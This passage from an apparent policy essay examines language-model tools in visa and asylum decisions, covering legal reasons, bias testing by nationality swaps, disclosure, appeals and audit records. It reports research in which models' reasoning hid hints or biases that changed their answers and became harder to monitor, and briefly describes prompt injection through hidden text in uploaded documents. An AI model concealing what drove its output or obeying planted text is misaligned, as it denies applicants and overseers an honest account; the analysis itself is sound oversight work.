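These arguments are strongest when the evidence allows only one result. If the applicant's passport is forged, it hardly matters what first made the officer suspicious. But many decisions about ties could reasonably go either way. An officer could have justified granting the pharmacist's visa just as well, so the false overstay may be the only reason she was refused. The cause of a refusal matters most in these borderline cases, where a court is also least likely to find the result unreasonable.

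Courts consider, to some extent, where reasons come from. Canadian judges will not accept a reason that a lawyer adds later. In *Ermakov*, a housing case from 1995, the English Court of Appeal warned against late evidence that changes the original reasons instead of clarifying them. These rules ensure that the reasons date from the decision, but they do not show what the officer relied on before writing them.

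Canadian applicants who suspect that a tool caused their refusal have generally had to prove it. According to Karas and Asadi, the Federal Court held in *Haghshenas* (2023) that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was used. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook had made the process unfair, but he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to miss a key consideration. Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants often cannot get the information they would need to show such a link. Applicants have had more success challenging visible defects in the reasons given for the refusal.

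That approach worked reasonably well for Chinook, whose stock phrases are easy to recognise. It also depends on inferring from the written reasons whether the officer considered the relevant evidence. Justice Battista held that the presence or absence of an analysis of that evidence is enough to establish this. An analysis is good evidence of consideration when officers write it themselves, but language models weaken the inference because they can produce the same analysis from a file that the officer has never opened.

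## Whether a model's explanation can count as legal reasons

An officer who asks a language model why it recommended a refusal will get a clear answer within seconds. Suppose the answer for the pharmacist from Tunis is that she started her job only four months ago and rents her home. Both facts are true and relevant, so the answer could form part of a justification. But it may not describe what produced the recommendation, a possibility researchers have been testing since at least 2023.

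### Four things that people call an explanation

A *rationale* is text that the model writes after its answer. The software gives the model the file, the recommendation and the officer's question, but no written record of how the model reached the recommendation. A rationale can show that the file contains grounds for refusal, but the same model could probably write a convincing rationale for granting the application.

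In *reasoning text*, which researchers call a chain of thought, the model works through the file in writing before it answers. It then calculates its answer from both the file and this text, so the reasoning text can affect the result, unlike a rationale written afterwards. But because the model also uses the file directly, a fact can influence the result without appearing in the reasoning.

Citations link a statement to a page of the file or a country report, so the reader can check whether that page supports it. They don't show whether the page affected the model's answer.

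*Internal readings* are meant to bypass the model's own account. While a model processes text, it represents the information as long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to put these numbers into words. One model turns the numbers into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately. It does not explicitly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

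### Experiments with planted hints

To test whether reasoning text is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, so most add the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

In an early demonstration from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in their example questions so that the position of the right answer formed a pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their reasoning. The review also describes a model given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". Its written solution looked like ordinary working, but an analysis of its internals showed that the model had worked backwards,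 choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models' reasoning text mentioned hints that had changed their answers. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

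Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The highest came from a newer DeepSeek model and was well above DeepSeek-R1's 39%, but comparisons between studies are rough because Young also found that three methods of grading the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The reasoning acknowledged the hint only 53.9% of the time when it was an answer suggested by the user, and an officer who types "this looks like a refusal to me" gives the model this kind of hint.

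The text that users see is less candid than the reasoning behind it. A keyword search by Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that the two diverged in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint had worked, and in 92.5% of such cases for the DeepSeek model with the most candid reasoning. A refusal letter is answer text, so an authority cannot get candid letters just by choosing a model with candid reasoning.

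Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to casework in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 public models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's preference. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a document retrieved by a tool. It either stated the preference outright or consisted of raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it.

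Gema and colleagues counted reasoning as candid only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, candid reasoning was less common when the evidence came from a retrieved document, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less common when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make it more candid.

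A user's politics are different from an applicant's nationality, but a visa or asylum file may well reach the model as retrieved documents, and the model may have to infer religion or ethnicity from names and places. The reasoning text was least candid under these conditions.

The most capable commercial models may be getting worse in this respect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research on how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Both measures are imperfect, but together they indicate that future models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An authority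 about to buy a newer commercial model therefore can't rely on a high score from a public model in early 2026.

There are reasons not to dismiss reasoning text altogether. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Reasoning text can also reveal prejudice. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave six models the start of a story about a Muslim man. In 34.2% of the cases that ended in a stereotype, the reasoning explicitly relied on a supposed statistic about the group.

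The reasoning text on a visa file is strong evidence of a problem if it relies on how people of one nationality usually behave, but only weak evidence that nationality played no part if it never mentions nationality. An authority should therefore keep the text and search it for improper grounds, but not offer it to a court as proof that there were none.

### What citations and internal readings add

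Software can confirm that a cited page exists, but a person usually has to judge whether the page supports the sentence, and only an experiment can show whether it affected the result. Low error rates add up over a long letter. If each citation has a 95% chance of supporting its sentence (an assumed figure) and errors are independent, the chance that all 12 citations in a letter support their sentences is only 54%.

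*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied a related failure, in which a model departs from a document it is supposed to follow. It tested models on sources whose content they were inclined to resist. When GPT-4o, reportedly the model behind the British asylum tools, departed from a source, its reasoning usually discussed the document's structure and gave no sign of the departure. In 65.1% of cases, Claude's reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. The study did not test citations, but a citation to the correct page would not reveal either failure unless someone read the page, which in an asylum case may be the claimant's own account of what happened to her.

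Readings of a model's internal states might reveal something that its text leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of these states could include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. A similar reading might show that a model had inferred an applicant's religion from her name, but it would not show that the inference affected the recommendation.

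The readings also contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, at a rate that does not fall with training (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). They also lack a reliable measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tried to recover a secret word that a model had learned but did not reveal. The reading tool's stated confidence gave no useful signal. Listing the possible answers and having the tool score each one worked better.

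Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but according to Lindsey's update they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An authority that rents a model through a commercial service would normally need the supplier's help to obtain a reading. For now, internal readings can suggest what to investigate, but they should not appear in a refusal letter as the explanation.

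### Changing only the nationality

Changing a fact is a more direct way to find out whether it matters. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) with seven models that decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. Their software produced two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and compared the decisions. Where the decision changed, the software checked whether the reasoning text had cited the attribute as a reason. They called an effect hidden if it was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

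In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Three other models approved loans 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more often when applications showed signs of good English, but their reasoning usually did not cite those signs. That effect would matter in visa files, because an applicant's English often depends on where they grew up.

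All the hidden gender and race effects favoured women or minority groups. That would not make them lawful, since an unstated advantage for one group disadvantages everyone else. The models are also no longer current, but authorities don't always use current ones. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o's decisions on various requests shifted with the person's stated age, gender and ethnic background, in both English and Dutch.

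A visa authority could run the same kind of test on nationality. In a hypothetical example, testers take 1,000 closed visitor-visa files and make two versions of each, identical except that the applicant is a national of country A in one and country B in the other. The model recommends granting or refusing the visa for each version.

| | Country B version: grant | Country B version: refuse |
|---|---|---|
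| **Country A version: grant** | 700 | 48 |
| **Country A version: refuse** | 18 | 234 |

The model recommends granting 748 applications from country A and 718 from country B, a difference of three percentage points. The recommendation changes in 66 files, with 48 changes favouring country A and 18 favouring country B. If nationality had no effect, about half of the changes should go each way, and a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one test in a thousand.

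To allow for variation between runs, testers should also run identical copies of the files. If this produces 18 changes in each direction, then roughly 18 of the 48 files refused only in the country B version reflect random variation, and the other 30 reflect nationality.

Suppose the testers then read the reasons and find that five of the 48 refusals mention nationality, while the other 43 cite a short time in a job, a rented home or little past travel. These 43 refusals cite true facts, but the same facts appear in the country A versions, where the model treated them as minor. A judge who read any one of the 43 might find nothing wrong with it, because the discrimination is visible only when someone compares the two versions.

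A test of this size would miss smaller effects. With the same random variation, a true difference of one percentage point would give about 28 changes against 18, which chance could easily produce. Detecting it reliably would take several thousand files. The altered files must also be believable. If testers change the passport but leave a national identity card from the other country, the contradiction may cause a refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the attributes they considered because changing them also changed something else.

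Nationality can be a lawful factor. Some visa rules treat nationalities differently, and when one of them applies, the stated reasons should refer to it. In asylum cases, nationality affects the danger a claimant would face on return, so swapping it in a test changes the merits of the claim. Testers of an asylum tool should instead change a detail that ought to make no difference, such as whether the claimant used an interpreter.

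### Whether an officer can adopt the model's text

The best argument for letting an officer sign reasons that a model wrote is that courts mostly review the reasons an authority has stated. In *Mehrara*, the judge showed limited interest in the officer's thoughts, which Administrative Law Matters links to deliberative secrecy, the general rule that courts do not examine an official's internal deliberations without some reason to suspect unlawfulness. If the officer's thoughts hardly matter to the court, it may not matter who drafted the reasons either.

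Officials also sign text that other people have written, and the Federal Court does not object to Chinook's templates in themselves. Human reasons are an imperfect record of what caused a decision, since an officer may form an impression of an applicant within a minute and look for grounds afterwards. It would be odd to reject a model's draft for a fault that courts tolerate in people.

This argument depends on whether the officer actually adopted the reasons. She should have checked the facts, considered the evidence against refusal, and concluded that she would refuse on those grounds herself, even if she did not think of them first. Neither her signature nor the quality of the text shows that she did any of this.

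Even when an officer sincerely adopts a model's reasons, an unlawful factor can remain in the decision. Suppose an officer receives one of the 43 refusals that do not mention nationality. She checks the facts, finds them correct and agrees that the case is weak. In a close case, she might also have agreed with a grant if she had received the country A version. Nationality has then still determined who was refused, even though she sincerely holds the reasons she gives.

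Fluent text can also make a poor decision harder to challenge. The applicants in *Mehrara* argued that the officer had "fettered" her discretion, meaning she had let the software limit her judgement. The judge called this speculative. According to Administrative Law Matters, the ruling means the authority need not give the court more detail about a tool unless the reasons themselves indicate that its use may have made the decision unreasonable or unfair. Reasons written by a more fluent model are less likely to contain such an indication.

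People also rationalise their decisions, but officers and models can be checked in different ways. Lawyers can sometimes question an officer, as they did in *Mehrara*, where the officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. Questioning a model would only produce more rationales. However, testers can give a model the same file thousands of times with different passports, and it will have no memory of the earlier versions. Nobody can do this with an officer. An authority that defends its model on the ground that people rationalise too should therefore have to check the model far more thoroughly than it can check its staff.

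Courts can reasonably accept a model's wording as an officer's justification if there is evidence outside the text that the officer adopted it as their own, such as findings the officer recorded before seeing the draft. Adopting the text cannot make it an account of what caused the model's recommendation, because the officer doesn't know what caused it.

### Three ways of using the model

The pharmacist's refusal letter might read the same in each of these cases, but its legal value would differ.

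| Role of the model | Can its text justify the refusal? | Can its text explain how the result arose? |
|---|---|---|
| It puts the officer's findings into words | Yes, if the letter matches adequate findings | Largely, because it repeats findings that came before it |
| It recommends refusal and the officer adopts its reasons | Only with evidence that the officer examined the case | No, but tests on the file can explain part of it |
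| Its score decides | Usually not | Only if the text reports the actual calculation |

The officer has already recorded findings on the pharmacist's job, the care of the pharmacist's mother and the pharmacist's earlier trips, and the model turns these findings into a letter. The letter can justify the refusal as well as one the officer typed herself, and the dated findings are good evidence of how she reached the result. The findings are still incomplete if a faulty summary misled the officer, so the authority also needs to disclose that she relied on a summary.

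**The model recommends refusal and the officer adopts its reasons.** The refusal letter can meet the duty to justify if the officer checked the file and weighed the evidence for a grant. The causal duty is harder to meet. If European officers almost always follow the model's recommendation, the recommendation itself could count as an automated decision under *SCHUFA*, and the pharmacist could then ask how the model used her data. The hint experiments show that a model's rationale is not a reliable account of how it used the data.

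Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it could be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, which an authority can test. Suppose it runs an applicant's file 20 times and the model recommends refusal 18 times. If the authority changes her time in the job from four months to a year, the model recommends refusal in four of 20 runs. If it instead changes her housing from rented to owned, the model recommends refusal in 17. The authority can then truthfully tell her that her short employment strongly affected the recommendation and that renting made almost no difference, even if the model's rationale gave both equal weight.

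The authority should also run the file through the model with a different nationality. If the model then recommends refusal much less often and no lawful rule explains the change, the officer should set the recommendation aside and decide the case from the source record. These runs explain only the model's recommendation, so the decision letter must give the officer's own grounds for agreeing with it.

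**The model's score decides.** Suppose a simple points system refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. The pharmacist gets 30 points for her short employment, 20 for having a sister in the country she wants to visit and 15 for renting, which makes 65. The authority can explain the refusal accurately because it can see how many points each factor added. It can also tell her that a year in the job would have removed 30 points and brought her below 60. If a language model writes the letter, the software should supply these figures, because otherwise the model may write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the calculation.

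Even a perfect explanation of the score would not justify the refusal under British or Canadian standards, because the points take no account of her two earlier trips or her mother's care. If a language model had rated her application from 1 to 100, there would be no points to read. The authority would have to run the model repeatedly to explain the number, and the number would still not be a response to her evidence.

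## Telling applicants and letting them challenge the decision

An authority can rerun an application with one fact changed to see how much that fact affected the model's output. An applicant who doesn't know that a model handled her case has no reason to ask for this test. To challenge the decision, she has to learn that a model was used, see what it produced, correct any mistakes, and then persuade the authority or a court to act, usually before a deadline.

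### Learning about the tool

The Home Office does not tell asylum claimants that a language model has summarised their interview. In April 2026 Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, said in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that the department releases no "process and/or tooling details" to claimants, and that adding AI had not changed this. In an August letter that Illingworth quotes, his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that claimants "are not specifically told".

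The department's reason for not telling claimants is that the summary is an additional aid and does not replace the requirement to review the full transcript. It gave this reason in a freedom of information reply, which the legal opinion for Open Rights Group reproduces. On this view, claimants have no more need to know about the summary than about any other aid an officer uses to read the transcript.

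Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, the barristers who gave the opinion, argue that claimants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how it is doing so, and to receive the summary. The common law requires a fairer procedure when more is at stake, and a wrong refusal can return someone to persecution. The summary also condenses sensitive facts that the claimant supplied, and she could correct mistakes if she saw it. The barristers also cite guidance in the government's AI Playbook that departments should be open about where they use algorithms. They conclude that the department's silence is "likely to be unlawful".

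*Eisai* (2008) is the most useful of the cases they cite. NICE, the body that advises on which medicines the health service should fund, had given a drug company only a read-only version of its cost-effectiveness model. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, so that the company could test the model. The Home Office could reply that NICE's model produced the figures behind its advice, whereas the asylum summary only helps an officer navigate a transcript.

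The strength of that reply depends on what officers read. British courts generally expect an authority to tell people the substance of the case against them, but not to hand over every internal note. The summary resembles an internal note if officers always read the whole transcript, but if some don't, they are deciding on the summary, and withholding it is hard to defend. Disclosing it would also reveal very little to the claimant, because it describes what she said herself.

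The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights, and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress.

Canada tells applicants more than Britain does. Kémy Adé's refusal letter carried a disclaimer about generative AI, and since July 2025 the immigration department (IRCC) has sent officers' decision notes with many refusals. IRCC's *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025) presents this change as giving people easier access to their personal information. But the disclaimer did not include what the tool had produced, and the notes contain the officer's reasons rather than the material the officer read. In May 2026 the immigration minister's press secretary told The Canadian Press (2026) that the department's AI tools help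 with "generating summaries for officers". An applicant to Canada, like a claimant in Britain, may therefore have a summary on file that she has never seen.

In the EU, the duty to tell applicants about high-risk systems starts in December 2027 and will not cover exempt summarisers. Johari (2026) points out that legislators agreed the delay only months after the European Commission announced a forum to speed up the use of AI in migration. In the United States, the budget office's minimum practices for high-impact AI do not include notifying the person affected.

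A useful notice describes what the software did and encloses the result: "Software summarised your interview of 3 March. The summary is enclosed. Please tell us by 24 March if it is wrong or leaves anything out." A standard disclaimer on every letter would not help much, because applicants would soon ignore it, or their lawyers would attack the software instead of looking for mistakes in its output.

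### What public registers add

A lawyer can learn from a public register that a tool exists and what to ask for, but not what happened in a particular case. British government departments must publish details of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In October 2026, Open Rights Group found that the Home Office's only entry on the register was the routing system for visit visas, and that neither asylum tool was listed.

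According to Illingworth, the Home Office says it began developing the tools before the standard became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively. That may explain a late entry, but the search tool had been in full use for more than a year. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered their own summarising tools.

Data protection and equality assessments could partly fill the gap. The Home Office has released the data protection assessments of the asylum tools only with redactions. In April 2026 a minister said on Parallel Parliament that the department intended to publish the equality assessments after the summarising tool was in full operation, but Illingworth still listed them as unpublished in October.

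Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish their impact assessments, and the immigration department has done so for triage tools. In each assessment, the department that runs the system describes its purpose, data and safeguards. An applicant can use these documents only if she knows which system handled her file, and Adé's disclaimer, as reported, did not name the system.

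The EU register will be the least useful to applicants because only the Commission and national regulators will be able to read its entries for migration systems. Unlike other public bodies, authorities that use these systems will not have to register a summary of their fundamental-rights assessment.

### Obtaining the output and correcting it

In Britain and the EU, data protection law gives applicants a way to obtain a language model's output that does not depend on the new AI rules. Article 15 of the GDPR, and Britain's own version of it, give people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month and free of charge. A summary of an applicant's asylum interview is clearly personal data.

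Article 16 then lets her correct inaccurate data and add what is missing, including through a statement of her own. If the summary leaves out the date of an arrest, she can ask the authority to add it without having to show that any sentence is false.

British law has an exemption for cases where disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The barristers advising Open Rights Group cannot foresee how it would apply to the summaries. They seem right about a neutral account of the claimant's own words, but a fraud warning on the same file might well be exempt.

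Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a refused claimant in Britain generally has 14 days to appeal, while the answer to a data request can take a month. Her lawyer should therefore ask for the summary soon after the interview. The lawyer need not wait for a notice, since Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision.

Canada also lets people abroad request their personal information, with a basic time limit of 30 days, but the department can release only what it has kept. Chinook spreadsheets are deleted daily, so evidence in them can be lost. In the United States, the Immigration and Nationality Act makes records about visa decisions confidential, so a freedom of information request usually produces little beyond what the applicant submitted.

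### Asking the authority to look again

Asking for reconsideration is the cheapest remedy when the mistake is obvious. Canada's immigration department reopened Adé's file after her lawyer wrote to it, but its officers have no general duty to reopen a refusal.

In Britain, many refused workers and students can apply for administrative review, in which another official checks the decision for errors. They generally have 28 days to request a review if they applied from abroad and 14 if they applied in Britain. Visitors and asylum claimants cannot use administrative review. The Home Office introduced these reviews in 2015 as a faster and cheaper alternative to some appeals. According to Electronic Immigration Network, inspectors who examined the system in 2025 found that long delays and too few staff undermined its purpose of correcting caseworkers' errors.

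Someone refused a US visitor visa can apply again by paying another fee, while someone refused an immigrant visa can submit further evidence within a year without paying again.

A second review can repeat the first mistake. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario lawyer, told The Canadian Press about an Afghan refugee client who won a judicial review because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. The department then copied the old reasons, including the error, into its new decision, and the client had to return to court. A language model's faulty summary, if left on the file, could also mislead a second officer, even one who writes new reasons. The authority should therefore keep the old output for the court but hide it from the second officer, who should work from the source record.

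### Appeals and judicial review

The table gives the usual routes and deadlines, which have many exceptions.

| System | Appeal on the facts | Only judicial review | Almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Most refused refugee claimants, within 15 days; sponsors of refused relatives, within 30 days | Visitors, students and workers, within 60 days for decisions made abroad or 15 days for those made in Canada | No group in law, but judicial review needs the court's permission |
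| Britain | Most asylum and human-rights claimants, within 14 days, or 28 days from abroad | Visitors, students, workers, and asylum claimants whose claims the Home Office certifies as clearly unfounded; promptly and within three months | No group in law, though a court case can cost far more than a visitor's trip |
| EU | Asylum claimants, usually within two weeks to a month, or five to ten days in some fast-track cases | Many short-stay visa applicants, depending on national law; one month in Germany, for example | No group, since *El Hassani* |
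| United States | Asylum claimants before an immigration judge, then an appeal board, then a federal court within 30 days of the final order | Few visa cases; the main exception concerns a citizen's own constitutional rights | Applicants refused at consulates |

Applicants with the weakest remedy most need to see what the tool did. An asylum claimant can win an appeal by showing that her account is true, without proving anything about the tool's summary. But someone refused a visitor visa who can only seek judicial review must find a legal fault in how the officer decided.

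Canada's Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to The Canadian Press. Some lawyers blame automation for poorer decisions, while the immigration department points to larger numbers of applications and decisions. The court figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The increase strains the only remedy most visa applicants have, because the court has 44 judges for all its work.

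Under a new Canadian law, more people will have to use this route. Refugee claimants must now claim within a year of arriving. Those who miss the deadline instead get a pre-removal risk assessment by an immigration officer, and they can challenge the result only in the Federal Court. The government has written to about 30,000 claimants to warn that their claims may be ineligible. If officers use machine-made summaries in these assessments, people at risk of persecution will have only the same limited remedy as someone refused a tourist visa.

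In *El Hassani* (C-403/16), decided in 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU countries must give refused visa applicants an appeal that reaches a court at some stage. Soufiane El Hassani, a Moroccan man, had applied to the Polish consul in Rabat for a visa to visit his wife and child, who were Polish citizens. The consul refused because he was not certain that El Hassani would leave on time, and refused again on reconsideration. Polish law did not allow a court to hear the case. Under the ruling, each country sets its own appeal procedure, as long as the remedy is effective, but a consulate's internal review is not enough on its own.

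In the United States, the doctrine of consular nonreviewability would prevent the applicant from Chennai from asking a judge to decide whether an officer had relied on a false summary. By statute, even the Secretary of State cannot grant or refuse a visa in the officer's place. Having an American spouse helps little after *Muñoz*. The applicant may have no notice of the tool, no access to its output and no court to hear the complaint, so internal supervision at consulates is unusually important.

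The British asylum appeal may soon change under a bill the government introduced on 30 June 2026 (Home Office, *Immigration and Asylum Bill 2026*, 2026). The House of Commons sent the Bill to the House of Lords on 18 November (Home Office, *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). It is not yet law. The House of Lords' *Order Paper for 6 January 2027* lists its second reading, the first main debate there, for that day.

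The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, in the version now before the Lords, would replace the First-tier Tribunal with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority for most asylum and human-rights appeals. The government wants faster decisions, and the current delays are serious. Asylum appeals that ended in the first three months of 2026 took an average of 67 weeks, according to *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (interim report)* (2026) from the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain.

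Critics doubt that the new body would be expert or independent enough. The Bar Council's *Second Reading Briefing Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) notes that "executive adjudicators" would need no legal qualification. Public Law Project's *Immigration and Asylum Bill 2026 Commons Second Reading Briefing* (2026) makes this criticism of all adjudicators, but under the Bill as it stands, senior ones would need two years' legal practice or comparable experience. The charity's point about independence is stronger, because the Home Secretary would appoint the authority's chair, who would then appoint the board responsible for its procedure. However, the Bill would require ministers to uphold the authority's independence and forbid them from using special access to adjudicators to try to influence particular decisions.

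The Bill would also limit how claimants can challenge an appeal decision. Where a further appeal to the Upper Tribunal is available, they could use only that appeal or the authority's own power to review its decisions. The MP Siân Berry proposed deleting this restriction because it prevents judicial review, according to UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026), but it remains in the Lords version. The restriction covers decisions by the new authority, so it would not by itself stop a judicial review of the Home Office's policy of withholding summaries. In individual appeals, access to a summary may depend on the authority's procedure rules, which should let adjudicators order the Home Office to produce it.

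### Showing that the tool mattered

In Canada, applicants have blamed software for decisions without seeing its output. In *Haghshenas* (2023 FC 464), the applicant, who had been refused a work permit, blamed AI in Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and that using software did not by itself make it unfair. Karas and Asadi conclude that, in practice, an applicant must connect the tool to a specific error, such as the officer's failure to consider evidence.

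The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554) asked for material that might reveal such a connection: the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the underlying Chinook spreadsheet. According to Administrative Law Matters, Justice Battista refused to add any of it to the court record. He considered the notes barely relevant, and the spreadsheet only organised information held elsewhere. He took the applicants' general concerns about risk indicators more seriously, but the official case notes confirmed that the system had flagged none on their file.

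The applicants still won because the reasons given for the refusal were inadequate, and the judge held that the court needed only their evidence and the refusal. This approach avoids long disputes about software when the fault is visible in the letter, and it gives the applicant a remedy without requiring her to understand the tool.

It does not help an applicant whose refusal letter looks sound. If the pharmacist could read the summary that attributed someone else's overstay to her sister, she would see the mistake at once. Without the summary, she cannot show that the tool affected the decision, and a Canadian court is unlikely to order disclosure without evidence that it did.

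The courts demand far more openness from lawyers than *Mehrara* requires of the department. Karas describes *Hussein* (2025 FC 1060), in which an immigration lawyer filed court papers containing judgments that an AI research tool had invented. The Federal Court held that lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI and check its output. This rule makes sense because judges rely on the citations they receive, but they also rely on an officer's reasons.

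The authority should release a standard file whenever a language model summarised an applicant's evidence, answered a question about her case or drafted a letter to her. She should not have to prove first that the model affected the decision. If the authority has not kept the file, the court should be free to infer that the officer missed any fact that the reasons do not mention. Some sound refusals could then be overturned because a file was lost, so the authority should be able to rebut the inference. English judges already withhold a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been the same without the error.

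### The minimum file

| What to keep | What it can reveal | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version, with the date and time of use | Whether the version had a known fault | The applicant, in the notice |
| Prompt and settings | Whether the instructions told the model to ignore something the law requires | A court or independent reviewer; the applicant gets a plain description |
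| List of documents the model received | Whether a document was missing, such as a second interview transcript | The applicant |
| Output exactly as the officer saw it | Inventions and omissions | The applicant, before the decision if possible |
| Edits, with the name of the person who made them | Which errors the officer corrected or added | The applicant, if she challenges the decision |
| Log of the pages the officer opened, with times | Whether the officer could have seen the missing fact | The applicant, if she challenges the decision |

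For a search tool, the output should include the officer's question, the passages the tool retrieved and the date of each country note. The Home Office already logs the questions.

The authority must save the model's output, because running the same prompt again may produce different text and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. It should keep the whole file for as long as the case record, or at least until every possible challenge has ended. The six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act would be far too short in Britain, where an asylum appeal now takes 67 weeks on average.

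Storage costs almost nothing. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, according to Illingworth. If each file takes up 200 kilobytes, excluding documents already in the case record, a year's files would total about 42 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone.

### Fraud, security and cost

The objection that disclosure helps fraud is strong for risk rules. If the Home Office published a profile that singled out six-month applications from one nationality at one visa centre, some dishonest applicants would ask for five months or apply elsewhere. An authority can reasonably keep such rules from applicants but show them to a court. The objection is weak for interview summaries, which contain what the applicant said and don't reveal how to deceive the next officer.

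The Home Office has a better security argument for withholding its prompt than the barristers acknowledge. They write that they cannot immediately see how disclosure would create a risk. But the AI Playbook, in a passage their opinion quotes, lists prompt injection among the threats specific to AI. In this attack, someone hides text in a document hoping that the model will follow it as an instruction, and knowing the real prompt could help them write that text. It is easier to hide such text in an uploaded bank statement than in an interview transcript typed by Home Office staff, so the argument is weaker for the summarising tool than for one that reads applicants' documents. In either case, the department could publicly describe what it instructs the model to include without publishing the prompt's exact wording.

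National security claims are harder to assess from outside. According to Open Rights Group's press release *New report* (2026), officials routinely cite national security to refuse information requests or to redact the answers until they are meaningless. Some of those refusals may be justified, and a court or regulator could check them, as with the trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Sending out summaries also takes staff time. Suppose one claimant in five replies with a correction, and an officer spends 15 minutes on each. For 1,000 claims, that adds 50 hours, compared with the 383 hours that the summaries might save. At £40 an hour, the extra work would cost £2,000. At £4,000 per appeal, preventing one appeal in every 2,000 claims would cover that cost.

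Written translations would change this calculation. At an assumed price of 10p a word, translating 1,000 summaries of 800 words each would cost £80,000, more than five times the value of the time saved. However, the transcript is also in English, so claimants already need help to read it. The lawyer or interpreter who goes through it with them could read out the two extra pages.

These objections justify partial disclosure. Every applicant would receive the notice and the output about her, but only a court or independent reviewer would see the exact prompt and the risk rules. British, Canadian and European authorities could start this under their existing laws. American consulates would probably need Congress to relax the confidentiality of visa records before they could hand over the output.

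## Auditing a tool in use

A claimant who sees the summary of her interview can correct a mistake in it, but she can't tell whether the tool makes the same mistake in other people's cases. To find out, an authority has to check a sample of the tool's outputs while officers are using it.

The Home Office has done some of this for its asylum summaries. Specialists inside the department checked 203 of them between April and July 2026. Illingworth gives the results, which came from freedom of information requests:

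| Result | Summaries | Share of the 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first review | 139 | 68% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% |
| Unexplained | 19 | 9% |
| Went to a second review | 56 | 28% |
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% |

Summaries go to a second review if they fail or a reviewer flags them. Reviewers may have flagged but not failed the 19 unexplained summaries, but in that case 64 summaries should have had a second review, not 56.

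### Defining a material error

An authority should define what counts as an error before reviewers read any summaries, because reviewers who make up the standard as they go will apply it differently. The Home Office already defines errors in decisions, and Tuckett reproduces its definitions. A minor error would not affect the outcome. A significant error weakens the reasoning and needs attention. A critical error means the outcome may not be reliable.

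These definitions can be adapted to interview summaries:

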